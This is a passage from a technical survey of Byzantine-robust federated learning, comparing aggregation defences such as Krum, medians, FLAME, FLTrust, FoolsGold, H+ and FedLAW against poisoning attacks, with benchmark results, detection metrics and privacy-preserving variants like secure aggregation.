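Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error is unavoidable for any method that treats clients interchangeably. If the server would get the same result after shuffling the clients' names in each round, there are problems on which its loss stays above the minimum by at least a constant times

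$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of attackers, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ the steepness of the loss. More training does not remove this error. As in the opening example, it grows as the loss becomes flatter.

The theorem covers Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. It also covers centred clipping on its own, because the previous aggregate contains no record of individual clients. It does not cover AFA, which keeps a trust score for each client, but those scores record only whether the client's updates passed the check. They cannot reveal a client that biases its updates slightly in the same direction every round if those updates always pass.

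Their remedy is worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. Averaging partly cancels random errors but leaves a constant malicious shift intact. If each new running average keeps 90% of the old one, the standard deviation among honest clients falls to 23% of its former value, so an attacker displaced by one old standard deviation now lies 4.4 new ones from the mean. To stay hidden, it has to reduce its shift in proportion, which cuts the drift over 100 rounds from 20 to about 4.6. The honest clients' accumulated error stays at roughly 1.6 (own arithmetic).

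The paper proves that momentum combined with a suitable robust method converges if all clients draw their data from the same source. Momentum averages updates over time, which removes random errors but not lasting differences between clients, so an attacker can still hide among hospitals whose patients consistently differ. Momentum also requires clients to take part often, which suits organisations better than phones. If attackers could take on new identities in every round, the error limit would apply to every method.

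### Newer defences against the same attacks

Recent defences have not solved the problem. Of the 2025 methods discussed earlier, the reputation system FLARE failed against the A Little Is Enough attack, while PRODIGY held up better than methods that use neighbour mixing against attackers who stayed within the honest spread. PRODIGY relies on colluding attackers sending very similar updates, so attackers who vary theirs might weaken it. In 2026, Che and colleagues restricted their similarity filter to the early rounds because they consider such filters unreliable late in training.

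Stealthy attacks are not always the most effective. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, plain random noise had a strong effect. But that result is an average over many defences, some of which stop crude attacks poorly, so an attacker who knows the server's method may still do better with a tailored attack.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Most of these experiments give the attacker 20% of the clients or more. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022), a study with two co-authors at Google, argues that this is unrealistic for systems with many devices. In an app with a billion installations, 25% of the clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and modify phones, at about $25 each, or take over other people's undetected, and then keep the malicious code working as the app changes.

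They distinguish two kinds of attacker. The first only corrupts the data on a device and leaves the training program alone, and they consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for this kind. The second breaks into the device and chooses the update itself, which an attacker must do for all the attacks in this section. They propose a limit of 0.01% for this kind. If a billion phones take part, 0.01% is still 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million to compromise at $25 each. Compromising 20% of the phones would cost $5 billion (own arithmetic).

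When so few clients are malicious, most rounds include no attacker. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, about one round in 200 includes one (own arithmetic). Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. At realistic shares of malicious clients, the strongest attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under all three defences. Even with 1% malicious clients, the loss was below one point in most settings. Norm clipping protected the model about as well as the other two methods, which need more computation.

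A slow attack might need more time, so the paper also tests 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients choosing their own updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than five points. The calculation from the start of this section suggests why. With 50 clients per round, about 250 malicious updates would arrive in total. If each is one standard deviation off in the same direction, the total drift is 5 standard deviations, compared with an accumulated random error of about 10. With 20% attackers, the drift would be 1,000 (own arithmetic).

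The result for plain averaging is less clear, because the reported loss with 0.01% attackers on FEMNIST is ten points in the introduction but about two in the results section. Plain averaging doesn't limit an update's length, so a single attacker can do severe damage in any round where it is selected.

For their realistic shares, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator prevents mass registration of fake clients. They studied only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors. They also warn that a competitor could profit from a loss of a few points of accuracy, which the operator might never notice because it doesn't know how accurate the model should have been.

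For federated learning between organisations, they argue that an attacker is unlikely to break into a bank or hospital with professional staff and stay there throughout training, or to find a participant willing to breach its contract. They tested only corrupted data in this setting and found no effect, even with plain averaging. The argument may be right, but it cannot rely on the share of compromised clients being small, because one compromised hospital among ten is 10% of the clients, and two are 20%, the share at which AFA lost most of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST.

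## Other ways to define the majority, and how they compare

AFA compares every client's update with an average that includes the bad clients' updates. Other defences also look for contributions that differ from the majority, but compare them with a different reference, such as a client's nearest neighbours, a median, the largest group of similar clients, or an update the server trains itself.

An invented round with two weights shows how much the choice matters. Ten clients send these updates:

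- Seven ordinary clients send (1, *y*), with *y* running from −0.3 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1.
- An honest hospital with rare data sends (0, 1).
- A faulty client sends (1000, 0), which has the right direction but is a thousand times too long.
- A stealthy attacker that wants to lower the second weight sends (0.9, −0.3).

The eight honest updates average (0.88, 0.13). Plain averaging of all ten returns (100.8, 0.07), and applying AFA's test to these updates does no better. The faulty client's update dominates the average, and the updates from the ordinary clients and the attacker point in almost the same direction, so all nine score above 0.94. The server therefore removes only the hospital and returns (112, −0.03) (own arithmetic).

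### Nearest neighbours

Krum judges an update by how close its nearest neighbours are. If the server expects $f$ bad clients among $n$, the score of client $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. The server takes the update with the lowest score as the aggregate and discards all the others. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

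In the invented round, with three expected bad clients, each score covers five neighbours. The hospital scores 9.15 and the faulty client about five million. The ordinary client that sent (1, −0.1) has the lowest score, 0.15, so its update becomes the aggregate. The attacker influenced this choice by giving that client another close neighbour. Without the attacker, the three ordinary clients in the middle would tie at 0.19. Multi-Krum with $m = 7$ keeps the attacker and drops the ordinary client that sent (1, 0.3), because the attacker has closer neighbours. It returns (0.99, −0.09) (own arithmetic).

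Krum can also wrongly select a client that returns the global model unchanged, which is an update of zero. If good updates have norm 1 and a pairwise cosine of $c$, the squared distance between two of them is $2(1-c)$, and the squared distance from each to the zero update is 1. When $c$ is below 0.5, the zero update is closer to the good updates than they are to one another. In the earlier example of ten clients with a cosine of 0.36, Krum with one expected bad client would give the zero update a score of 7.0 and each good update 8.7. It would therefore select the zero update, and the global model would not change in that round (own arithmetic).

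### Medians

In the invented round, the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each weight, is (1, 0). The faulty client's 1,000 has no more effect than a value of 1.1 would, because only its rank matters.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point $v$ that minimises the total distance

$$\sum_i \lVert v-u_i\rVert .$$

No general formula gives the geometric median, so the server approximates it in several passes. In each pass it averages the updates again, giving less weight to those further from the previous estimate. RFA is a well-known version of this method. The result in the invented round is again (1, 0). A client's influence on the geometric median does not grow with its distance from it, so the faulty client has no more influence than the attacker or the hospital (own arithmetic).

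Neither median reflects the hospital's direction here. Neither one classifies individual clients either, so a server that uses a median still hasn't identified the faulty device and has nothing to enter in a trust score.

### The largest group by angle

FLAME, a defence against backdoors, separates the direction of an update from its length. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server takes these steps:

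1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of updates.
2. Group the clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups without being told how many there are, and keep the main group.
3. Shorten every remaining update that is longer than the median norm.
4. Average the results and add random noise in proportion to the median norm, to weaken any backdoor that is left.

In the invented round, nine clients' updates point within 35 degrees of one another, and the hospital's update is at a right angle to the middle of the group. If the clustering treats those nine as one group, FLAME keeps the faulty client but shortens its update from a length of 1,000 to about 1.01. The result before FLAME adds noise is (0.98, −0.03) (own arithmetic). AFA's cosine test also doesn't detect the excessive length, but in FLAME the clipping makes this error harmless.

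If 60% of honest clients hold one kind of data and 40% another, and their updates form two separate groups, the server discards the smaller group entirely. Clipping can't lengthen an update, so if a client sends a tiny update in the right direction, the server keeps it and training slows slightly.

### The server's own update

FLTrust does not look for a majority at all. The server holds a small, clean dataset and trains on it in every round, which gives it an update $u_0$ of its own. Each client gets the trust score

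$$S_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{u_i\cdot u_0}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert}\right),$$

the cosine similarity with negative values set to zero. The server then rescales each update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i .$$

If the server's update in the invented round is (1, 0), the faulty client's update shrinks to (1, 0) and does no harm. The stealthy attacker gets a trust score of 0.95, almost as much as the ordinary clients. The hospital gets a score of 0, and the result is (0.98, −0.03), as with FLAME.

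If the server's data included some of the hospital's rare images, the server's update might be (0.8, 0.6). The hospital would then score 0.6 and receive 8% of the total weight, compared with 10% under equal weights (own arithmetic). Whether the model learns from an unusual client therefore depends on what data the server has collected.

Rescaling lengthens short updates as well as shortening long ones. It restores a correct update that a fault has multiplied by 0.001 to full length, which neither clipping nor a median can do. It also lengthens a tiny random update, but in a large network that update's cosine with $u_0$ is close to zero, so it gets almost no weight. An unchanged model gives a zero update, which has no direction, so the server has to catch it before dividing by its length.

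FLTrust needs no honest majority, because the server computes the reference update from its own clean data and attackers cannot alter it. If nine of ten clients reverse their updates, all nine get a score of zero. However, clean data can be hard to obtain. A company may be able to collect its own examples of typed text, but a server that coordinates hospitals may have no patient records.

### Too much similarity

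FoolsGold treats high similarity as a sign of an attack. It targets an attacker who registers many false clients, whose updates resemble one another because they share a goal. Honest clients with different data should vary more. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and compares the sums in pairs by cosine similarity, using only the parts of the output layer that matter most for the predictions. It then gives less weight to clients that closely match another client. A correction called pardoning protects honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker.

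If the clients kept sending updates like those in the invented round, FoolsGold would give the hospital the most weight and reduce the weight of the seven ordinary clients because they agree with one another. It therefore suits honest clients with different data, the condition AFA and Krum handle worst. FoolsGold can detect attackers only if at least two act alike, because it treats a lone attacker or faulty client with an unusual update as a valuable source of new information.

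PRODIGY, discussed in the section on noisy clients, combines this idea with a preference for clients that are close to others.

### Repeated comparison with a robust reference

In H+, the 2025 method whose length penalty appeared in the section on faulty clients, the reference can come from another defence. If the server has clean data or knows some clients to be honest, it uses their update. Otherwise it first runs a method such as Krum or the median and uses the result only for comparison:

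1. Pick a random set of weights.
2. Score each client by how closely its values for those weights match the reference, minus the penalty for an unusual length.
3. Keep the $N$ clients with the highest scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps $K$ times and average the clients that made the list every time.

With sampling, the comparison takes little computation even for large networks, but the last step can exclude honest clients. An honest client with a 95% chance of appearing on each list would appear on all ten lists from independent repetitions only 60% of the time (own arithmetic).

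Zuo and colleagues tested H+ with 50 clients for 100 rounds, starting from pre-trained networks. The table gives the highest accuracy reached on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with very uneven data and 40% attackers.

| Attack | Source of the reference | Source method alone (%) | With H+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Krum | 22.3 | 53.1 |
| Random noise | Coordinate-wise median | 24.0 | 53.3 |
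| A Little Is Enough | Coordinate-wise median | 28.7 | 53.0 |
| Inner-product manipulation | Krum | 5.7 | 53.3 |
| Inner-product manipulation | Geometric median | 0.7 | 14.4 |

Zuo and colleagues warn that H+ gives no benefit where the method that supplies its reference fails. The result in the fourth row looks better than this warning suggests, since Krum alone reached only 5.7%. This may be because a reference only has to rank the clients correctly, which is easier than serving as the update itself. H+ also averages updates from many clients, while Krum uses only one, and averaging would raise accuracy on uneven data even without attackers. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from better detection.

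The server also has to choose $N$, ideally the number of honest clients. In a test with clean data, 60% attackers and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ideal value was 20. Setting $N$ to 15 lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the attack and the data. With $N = 25$, every list had to include at least five attackers, but accuracy rose in four of the eight cases and fell by at most 2.3 points in the others (own arithmetic). The repetition probably removed attackers that appeared on only some of the lists.

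With clean data and 90% of clients sending random noise, H+ reached 42.4% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 29.6% for FLTrust. This gap is weak evidence that H+ resists attack better, because something other than the share of attackers was probably limiting FLTrust's accuracy. FLTrust reached only 32.2% with 50% attackers, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed near 46% at both levels.

### Weights that the server learns

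Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the clients' shares in the average as something to optimise along with the model. Their method, FedLAW, needs two exchanges with the clients per round. The clients first send their gradients $g_i$, and the server combines them with the current weights $w_i$ to make a trial model. The clients then return their losses $\tilde f_i$ and gradients $\tilde g_i$ on the trial model. Before the final adjustment, client $i$'s new weight is

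$$h_i = w_i + \alpha\beta\Big\langle g_i,\; \sum_j w_j\tilde g_j\Big\rangle - \beta \tilde f_i,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. A client gains weight if its gradient points in the direction that would lower the weighted loss further, and loses weight if it reports a high loss. The server keeps the $s$ largest values, sets the rest to zero and adjusts the remainder so that they add up to one and none exceeds a limit $t$.

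The middle term is an inner product, not a cosine, so a client with a very long gradient in roughly the right direction would gain a lot of weight. Parsa and colleagues therefore assume that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one, which the server can enforce approximately by clipping. The last term relies on losses that the clients report themselves. An attacker can report a loss of zero, and an honest client with rare data may report a high one.

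FedLAW was tested with 200 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each class had a home group of 20 clients, which received either 60% or 90% of its images. On CIFAR-10, with the 60% split and 40% of clients training on flipped labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, and the next best method, Bulyan, reached 62.2%. FedLAW did worse than plain averaging against the A Little Is Enough attack on MNIST, reaching 70.1% compared with 84.2%, with the 90% split and 40% attackers. FedLAW had to exclude at least 80 clients in every round, so if the attackers' updates looked typical, many of those 80 must have been honest.

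### Three kinds of client under each design

The table shows what the rules imply for each kind of client. "Unusual" means honest clients with rare or badly corrupted data, since mild noise hardly changes an update.

| Method | Similar to what? | Stealthy attacker | Unusual client | Faulty client | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Nearest neighbours | May be the one selected | Discarded | Long updates discarded, an unchanged model may be selected | Known limit on bad clients, similar data |
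| Multi-Krum | Nearest neighbours | Usually kept | Discarded | Long updates discarded, an unchanged model may be kept | As for Krum |
| Coordinate-wise median | Middle value of each weight | Can shift each weight slightly | Little influence | Limited influence | Honest majority, similar data |
| Geometric median | Point closest to all updates | Can shift the result slightly | Little influence | Limited influence | Honest majority, similar data |
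| FLAME | Main group by angle | Kept if its angle is normal | Discarded | Long updates shortened, wrong directions discarded | Honest majority forming one group |
| FLTrust | Server's own update | Nearly full weight | Depends on the server's data | Length corrected, opposite directions ignored | Clean, representative data |
| FoolsGold | Other clients' histories, with similarity penalised | Colluders lose weight, a lone attacker may not | Gains weight | A lone one may keep its weight | Honest clients differ, attackers act alike |
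| H+ | Robust or clean reference | Kept if it stays close to the reference | Often discarded | Unusual lengths penalised | Sound reference, estimated number of bad clients |
| FedLAW | Direction that lowers the weighted loss | Can stay in, and can report a false loss | May lose weight | Needs a limit on length | Estimated number of bad clients, mostly truthful losses |

None of these rules reliably both keeps the unusual client and excludes the stealthy one. FoolsGold comes closest, but only when the attackers collude and the honest clients differ from one another.

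### The FLPoison benchmark

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose their own attacks, data and settings, so results such as those for H+ and FedLAW are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues built a common test bed, FLPoison, and ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They used two datasets, two training procedures, and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings. In one procedure, clients send a gradient after a single pass of training, and in the other they train for several passes first. The non-IID data came from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5, which splits the data less unevenly than the 0.1 used in the tests of neighbour mixing.

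AFA is not among the 17 defences. The next table gives the accuracy of the defences most similar to it. I averaged the published figures over the eight attacks in which clients manipulate their updates directly and over both training procedures.

| Method | MNIST, IID (%) | MNIST, non-IID (%) | CIFAR-10, IID (%) | CIFAR-10, non-IID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 73.2 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 54.0 |
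| Krum | 71.2 | 45.7 | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.9 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 58.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.9 | 56.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 74.0 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| FLAME | 90.2 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 59.9 |
| FLTrust | 94.4 | 89.6 | 74.1 | 70.1 |
| FoolsGold | 79.3 | 61.3 | no result | no result |

With IID data, FLAME and FLTrust preserved most of the model's accuracy. With non-IID data, only FLTrust did so on both datasets, and Krum was less accurate than plain averaging on both. The test conditions favoured FLTrust because the server's data came from the same distribution as the clients'. Accuracy would probably be lower for an operator with less representative data. FoolsGold has no result for CIFAR-10 because its settings did not carry over to that dataset and the runs failed.

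The losses on non-IID MNIST come mainly from the attacks. Without an attack, average accuracy over all defences was 97.7% with IID data and 92.6% with non-IID data (own arithmetic). Stealthy attacks account for much of the remaining loss. When clients trained for a single pass, average accuracy fell from 87.2% with IID data to 27.6% with non-IID data under Min-Max, and from 88.7% to 31.6% under A Little Is Enough. Under random noise, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 66.2%. This pattern is expected if stealthy attackers hide in the differences between honest clients. It also means that the small losses in the 2021 tests of AFA on evenly divided MNIST data don't show how AFA would do with uneven data.

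The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-10. With several passes of training, average accuracy under Min-Max was 73.9% with IID data and 71.7% with non-IID data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more local training gives the server steadier updates to evaluate, but with the same change, Min-Max still reduced average accuracy on non-IID MNIST to 35.2%.

Bucketing was designed for non-IID data but came last on both datasets, with overall averages of 38.5% and 41.1%. The benchmark used it with Krum, which tolerates fewer bad clients when clients are grouped. With 50 clients, Krum tolerates up to 23 bad ones on its own and up to 11 with groups of two (own arithmetic).

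In another test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers among 50 clients from five to 24. Average accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum, about 20% with FLAME and about 1% with FLTrust. Krum's limit is just under 24 attackers, so some of its loss of accuracy was predictable.

These averages give every attack the same weight, so a method that stops seven attacks and fails completely against the eighth can still average well. The attacks also used the settings from their original papers. Zhang and colleagues note that A Little Is Enough did little damage on CIFAR-10 because its formula produced too small a shift, so an attacker who tuned the settings could probably do more damage.

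### Why accuracy does not show which clients a server removed

FLPoison reports accuracy and attack success, but not how many good and bad clients each defence removed. The other seven attacks in the benchmark corrupt the training data, mostly to plant a backdoor. The next table gives averages over these attacks on CIFAR-10, which show how misleading accuracy can be. Attack success is the share of targeted test images that the final model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

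| Method | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median (RFA) | 75.5 | 51.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 73.7 | 54.5 |
| FLTrust | 71.3 | 46.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 68.0 | 8.6 |
| FLAME | 67.8 | 17.9 |
| Plain averaging | 64.2 | 57.9 |
| Krum | 61.8 | 9.0 |

The geometric median produced the most accurate models, but the backdoor attack still worked on more than half of the targeted images. Krum stopped most of the attacks, although its models were the least accurate. An operator who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose the wrong method against backdoors. FLTrust, the best defence against manipulated updates, was much weaker against backdoors, presumably because a backdoored update can agree well with the server's update on the main task.

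Accuracy can also stay high when the server removes the wrong clients. If 100 clients hold similar data, discarding 30 good ones hardly changes the average. Keeping bad clients may also do little harm, as with the noisy clients in AFA's CIFAR-10 test.

The reverse happens when attackers hold data that the model needs. In the FedLAW tests, Parsa and colleagues placed the malicious clients in as few home groups as possible. With 40% of clients malicious, four groups were entirely malicious. If 90% of each class was in its home group, a filter that removed exactly the malicious clients would leave less than 7% of the training images for four of the ten classes (own arithmetic), and accuracy would fall.

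#### Precision and recall

Detection needs its own measures. If the server flags some clients as bad, the two usual ones are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{bad clients flagged}}{\text{all clients flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{bad clients flagged}}{\text{all bad clients}} .$$

Low precision means the server is discarding good clients, and low recall means it is missing bad ones. A server can reach perfect recall by flagging every client, so neither figure is enough on its own.

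Parsa and colleagues count a client as flagged if its weight is at most 0.0001. They report recall often close to 1 for flipped labels, reversed gradients and backdoors. In their hardest detection test, half of the malicious clients reversed their gradients and the other half sent the global model with added noise. On CIFAR-10, with 40% malicious clients and 90% of each class in its home group, precision was 0.848 and recall 0.899. FedLAW therefore caught about 72 of the 80 malicious clients and wrongly flagged about 13 of the 120 honest ones (own arithmetic).

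Parsa and colleagues set $s$ from the true share of malicious clients, which helped FedLAW in this test. With their settings, at least 110 and at most 120 clients had to have a weight above zero, so the server had to flag between 80 and 90 clients whatever updates it received. Flagging that many at random would have given a recall of 0.40 to 0.45 (own arithmetic), so FedLAW did identify malicious clients, but without having to estimate their number. If the number is unknown, Parsa and colleagues suggest starting with $s = n$ and lowering it gradually.

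With 10% malicious clients on MNIST, FedLAW's recall in the combined attack was only 0.7. It classified 94% of clients correctly, but a server that flagged nobody would have reached 90%. FedLAW missed six of the 20 malicious clients and wrongly flagged about six honest ones (own arithmetic). The detection results do not cover A Little Is Enough, the attack under which FedLAW did worse than plain averaging.

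Parsa and colleagues consider precision less important in practice when most clients are honest. That is reasonable if the wrongly flagged clients are interchangeable with the others. But in the CIFAR-10 test, each class had only 20 clients in its home group. If the 13 wrongly flagged clients all came from one honest group, the server would lose about two thirds of the main source of images for that class (own arithmetic). Precision would be the same if the 13 came from six different groups.

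## When encryption or added noise hides the updates

All the filters discussed so far need each client's update, which can reveal private data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, note that someone who inspects a phone user's latest update can sometimes learn individual words the user typed. Their remedy, secure aggregation, gives the server only the sum of the updates. The sum is enough for federated averaging, but a similarity test needs the individual updates. According to *CQSA* (2026), a server that cannot see them is less able to detect Byzantine clients.

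### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients, A, B and C, each hold a single weight, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 130 becomes 30. Client C is faulty and its weight is far too large. Each pair of clients shares a random number: 37 for A and B, 81 for A and C, and 24 for B and C. The first client of each pair adds the number to its weight and the second subtracts it.

| Client | Weight | Masks | Number sent |
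|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +37, +81 | 30 |
| B | 15 | −37, +24 | 2 |
| C | 60 | −81, −24 | 55 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the numbers the clients send add up to 87, the same total as the three weights. The server cannot tell that C's weight is unusual, because random masks make each client's number equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99.

If C loses its connection before sending, its masks no longer cancel, and A's and B's numbers add up to 32 instead of 27. Bonawitz and colleagues have each client split its secret key among the others beforehand, so that a minimum number of them can rebuild it and the server can subtract the leftover masks. But if C was merely slow, the server could use the rebuilt key to unmask C's late message. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own, and the other clients help the server remove only one of the two kinds of mask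 for any given client.

With 1,024 clients and about a million weights, the protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unprotected. With 16,384 clients and about 17 million weights, it sends 1.98 times as much. Pairwise masks are still used, for example in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies them to models trained on recordings of brain activity. Its clients convert their weights to integers within a fixed range before masking them. This can limit the effect of an accidental fault, but an attacker can ignore the range. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that masking lets an attacker submit any erroneous weights.

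The server also can't look for a bad client by repeating the sum without that client, because subtracting the second sum from the first would reveal the client's model. AFA's repeated averaging would leak models in this way.

### Comparing updates without seeing them

One solution divides the information between two servers. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), the first server holds each update with a random mask added to it, and an encrypted copy of the mask. The second server holds the decryption key. With a suitable encryption scheme, the first server can multiply and add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It sends only totals to the second server, which recovers the update's norm and its cosine similarity to a reference.

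The second server thus learns each client's cosine and norm, which are enough to reject faulty clients by the length of their updates and clients whose updates point in a very different direction. It still accepts stealthy attackers and rejects honest clients with unusual data, as it would without encryption. The two numbers together also reveal how far the update extends in the direction of the reference. A dishonest server could choose a reference to probe for something specific, such as weights associated with one word.

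*Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) also keeps a cosine test private, with a reference derived from a clean dataset held by the server. Its results on CIFAR-10 were comparable to FLTrust's. According to the paper, cosine-based defences are still not fully understood and may have weaknesses beyond their known vulnerability to backdoors.

Comparing clients in pairs reveals more and takes more computation than comparing each client with one average. The distances between all pairs of updates give a server the shape of the whole group, though not its position or orientation. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, point out that it is unclear what else such distances might reveal. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, timed a private version of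 FLAME, which groups clients by the angles between their updates. One round with 32 clients and 11 million weights took the servers 14,840 seconds, about four hours. Comparing each client with one average, as AFA does, would need about an eighth as many products of full-length vectors, which still suggests about half an hour per pass (own arithmetic).

### Shrinking the vectors first

The same 2025 paper proposes ABBR, which reduces this cost by comparing much shorter vectors. Each client splits its model into two random-looking parts that add up to the model, and sends one to each of two servers. Each server can add and subtract these parts on its own, but the servers must exchange data to multiply them.

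ABBR exploits this difference. To produce each entry of the short vector, both servers go through all the weights and add or subtract each one according to the same list of random signs. This needs no multiplication of secret values. The servers then run the filter on the short vectors and average the accepted models at full length. The short vectors need

$$k \ge \frac{4+2\eta}{\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3}\,\ln n$$

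entries for $n$ clients, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted relative error and $\eta$ controls how often a larger error may occur. With the settings used, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, 32 clients need 2,332 entries instead of 11 million.

Write $L_i$ for client $i$'s model and $L_i'$ for its short version, rescaled to keep lengths comparable. For any given pair, with probability at least $1-2/n^{1+\eta/2}$,

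$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert L_i-L_j\rVert^2 \le \lVert L_i'-L_j'\rVert^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\lVert L_i-L_j\rVert^2 .$$

With 32 clients there are 496 pairs, and the guarantee allows about five of them to fall outside these limits. The typical error should be only about 3% (own arithmetic).

The paper gives a separate bound for cosine distance, $D = 1-\cos$. Its value $D'$ after shrinking satisfies

$$\frac{D-2\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \le D' \le \frac{D+2\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

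This guarantee is weak for nearly parallel vectors, such as full client models. For a true cosine of 0.98, it ensures only that the new cosine is at least 0.80. Applying the distance bound to the same vectors, scaled to length one, raises this minimum to 0.976 (own derivation).

The table adds together the setup and online times for FLAME.

| Weights | Clients | Full-length vectors (seconds) | ABBR (seconds) |
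|---|---|---|---|
| 266,000 | 32 | 502 | 22 |
| 266,000 | 128 | 8,050 | 405 |
| 11 million | 32 | 14,840 | 133 |
| 11 million | 128 | stopped after 30,000 | 961 |

With 32 clients and the larger network, the servers exchanged 3.5 gigabytes during setup instead of about 17,000. The paper reports almost the same resistance to attacks as with full-length vectors. The servers learn which clients pass and, by default, how much each accepted update is shortened. The privacy guarantee fails if the two servers collude, because they can add their parts and recover every model.

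ABBR finds the same kinds of client as the filter it runs, except that small errors in distance can make it accept an attacker in place of an honest client. To limit the damage, the servers scale any accepted update whose norm exceeds the median down to the smallest norm in the round. If a faulty client returns the global model unchanged, the smallest norm is zero, so every accepted update above the median is scaled to zero (own derivation). The servers should exclude such clients before finding the minimum.

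### Proving that an update has a permitted length

A client can also keep its update hidden and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the update's norm lies within set limits. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof must refer to the same vector that the client masks and sends, since otherwise the client could submit a different vector that breaks the limits.

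The server learns only that the update's norm is within the permitted limits. Like SignGuard's bounds, these limits can catch faulty clients but not stealthy or noisy ones whose updates have a normal length. Each client must do extra work because the proof has to cover all its weights. The studies cited here did not measure such proofs, so the overhead can't be reliably compared with ABBR's.

### Testing groups instead of individuals

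FedGT keeps secure aggregation but applies it to small, overlapping groups of clients. If a client belongs to groups 1 and 5, and only those two groups produce bad models, that client is the likely cause. In the experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four. The server tested each group's model on 100 labelled images and examined its weights, then calculated which clients were most likely to be malicious.

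The server learns the sum for each group and can learn more by combining the sums of overlapping groups. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose the groups so that any combination of sums still contains at least four clients. This gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among four clients, which is weaker than among all 15. The test round needs about twice the usual traffic, but they ran only one per training run.

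The next table shows the results with five malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 they relabelled horses as deer, and on a set of skin images they relabelled melanomas as moles. FedGT has two versions. One flags as many clients as are estimated to be malicious, and the other flags every client whose likelihood of being malicious passes a threshold. For the skin images, accuracy is the average over the classes.

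| Method | CIFAR-10, attack success (%) | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | Skin images, attack success (%) | Skin images, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 38.4 | 78.1 | 38.7 | 60.3 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 25.2 | 79.7 | 38.5 | 61.7 |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6 | 79.5 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3 | 76.5 | 17.7 | 54.9 |
| Malicious clients known and removed | 3.7 | 80.5 | 20.0 | 61.0 |

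The threshold version stopped most of the attacks but also removed too many honest clients. This did the most harm on the skin images, where clients' data differed because it came from different imaging systems. Xhemrishi and colleagues found that FedGT sometimes flagged honest clients with very unusual data, and that removing them as well could reduce attack success more than removing only the malicious clients.

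A client that ruins its group's model is easy to notice, so group testing should find most seriously faulty clients. Stealthy attackers become harder to find. An attacker's update one standard deviation from the honest mean moves the average of four clients by only a quarter of a standard deviation, while the averages of honest groups vary by half a standard deviation. The method also fails when there are many attackers. If five of 15 clients are attackers, a group of four has only a 15% chance of containing none, so on average about one of the eight groups has no attackers (own arithmetic). An attacker could also behave well until the test round is over.

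### Noise added for privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one training example. When clients apply it themselves, each one limits the influence of every example and adds random noise to its update before sending it. Much of the noise cancels when the server averages many updates, but each client's update may consist mostly of noise.

If two updates have the same length and each receives independent noise $r$ times as long, their cosine falls to about

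$$\frac{\cos(u,v)}{1+r^2}.$$

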